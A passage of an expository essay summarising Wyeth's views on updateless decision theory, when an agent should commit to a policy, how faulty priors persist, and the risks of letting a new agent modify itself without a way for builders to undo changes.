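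A prior from before the agent existed contains only what pure reason can supply about the universe. Wyeth expects this to magnify any fault in the prior, and isn't sure that any prior would be safe here without near-perfect knowledge of our universe. A faulty prior is more dangerous here than in ordinary Bayesian reasoning, where evidence can correct it. An updateless agent may keep acting on the mistake, as it did with the visitors' rewards in Lizard World.

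Suppose the prior dates instead from shortly after the agent came into being, when it knows some basic facts. Wyeth asks why the agent wouldn't make its commitments then. It can't think through every possible commitment at once, so it makes them retroactively, when it sees that they would have been valuable. On this account, updateless choice makes up for slow thinking by letting the agent evaluate commitments later, using its early prior. Wyeth objects to extending this approach to beliefs about logic, because an agent that was once wrong about mathematics could then follow a foolish strategy forever.

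Wyeth proposes instead that the agent commit using everything it currently knows. It applies evidential decision theory to whole policies rather than single acts, and adopts the policy it expects to do best from here on. It should do well in Newcomb-like problems that it anticipated, which Wyeth thinks is arguably all we can reasonably ask.

Suppose an agent commits on Monday to whatever policy looks best by its beliefs that day. It will pay Omega if it learns the result of the fair coin on Tuesday and has allowed for such games, but it will refuse if it learned the result on Sunday. An updateless agent with a prior from Saturday would pay in both cases. By Saturday's beliefs, refusing costs an expected $450. In return, mistakes the agent corrected before Monday no longer affect its policy.

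The agent in Wyeth's proposal commits to a policy and judges it at the same date, so the rule about waiting applies to it as it does to Pindyck's firm. Waiting improves the agent's beliefs, but the agent loses the benefit of any commitment it would have made about facts it learns while waiting.

Wyeth admits that this approach may inherit many of the problems of updateless choice. If the agent can modify itself without restriction, it might start as soon as it is created, when it knows almost nothing. Ignorance of logical facts may be somewhat less dangerous, because the agent uses the ones it knows each time it modifies itself and may need to do a lot of mathematics before it sees any reason to change. But evidential decision theory doesn't reliably recommend its own continued use, so the agent might make increasingly obscure changes until it has a policy that nobody understands. Wyeth grants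 that the scheme feels improvised, although it may still be possible to analyze its behavior one problem at a time.

A cautious prior could help either kind of agent. Wyeth leaves open that someone might construct one under which nearly all commitments look bad until the agent is more capable. In the timing problem, an agent that put its initial error cost at 1,000 would wait until step 10. If the true cost were 40, it would get 3.18, which is less than the 10.36 it could have got but much better than the −10 from committing at once.

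Wyeth also thinks it is unsafe to give any new agent the ability to modify itself unless someone can undo the changes and restart it. Builders could withhold that ability until the agent knows more, but they would then be choosing when it commits, and would have to estimate how bad its early beliefs are.
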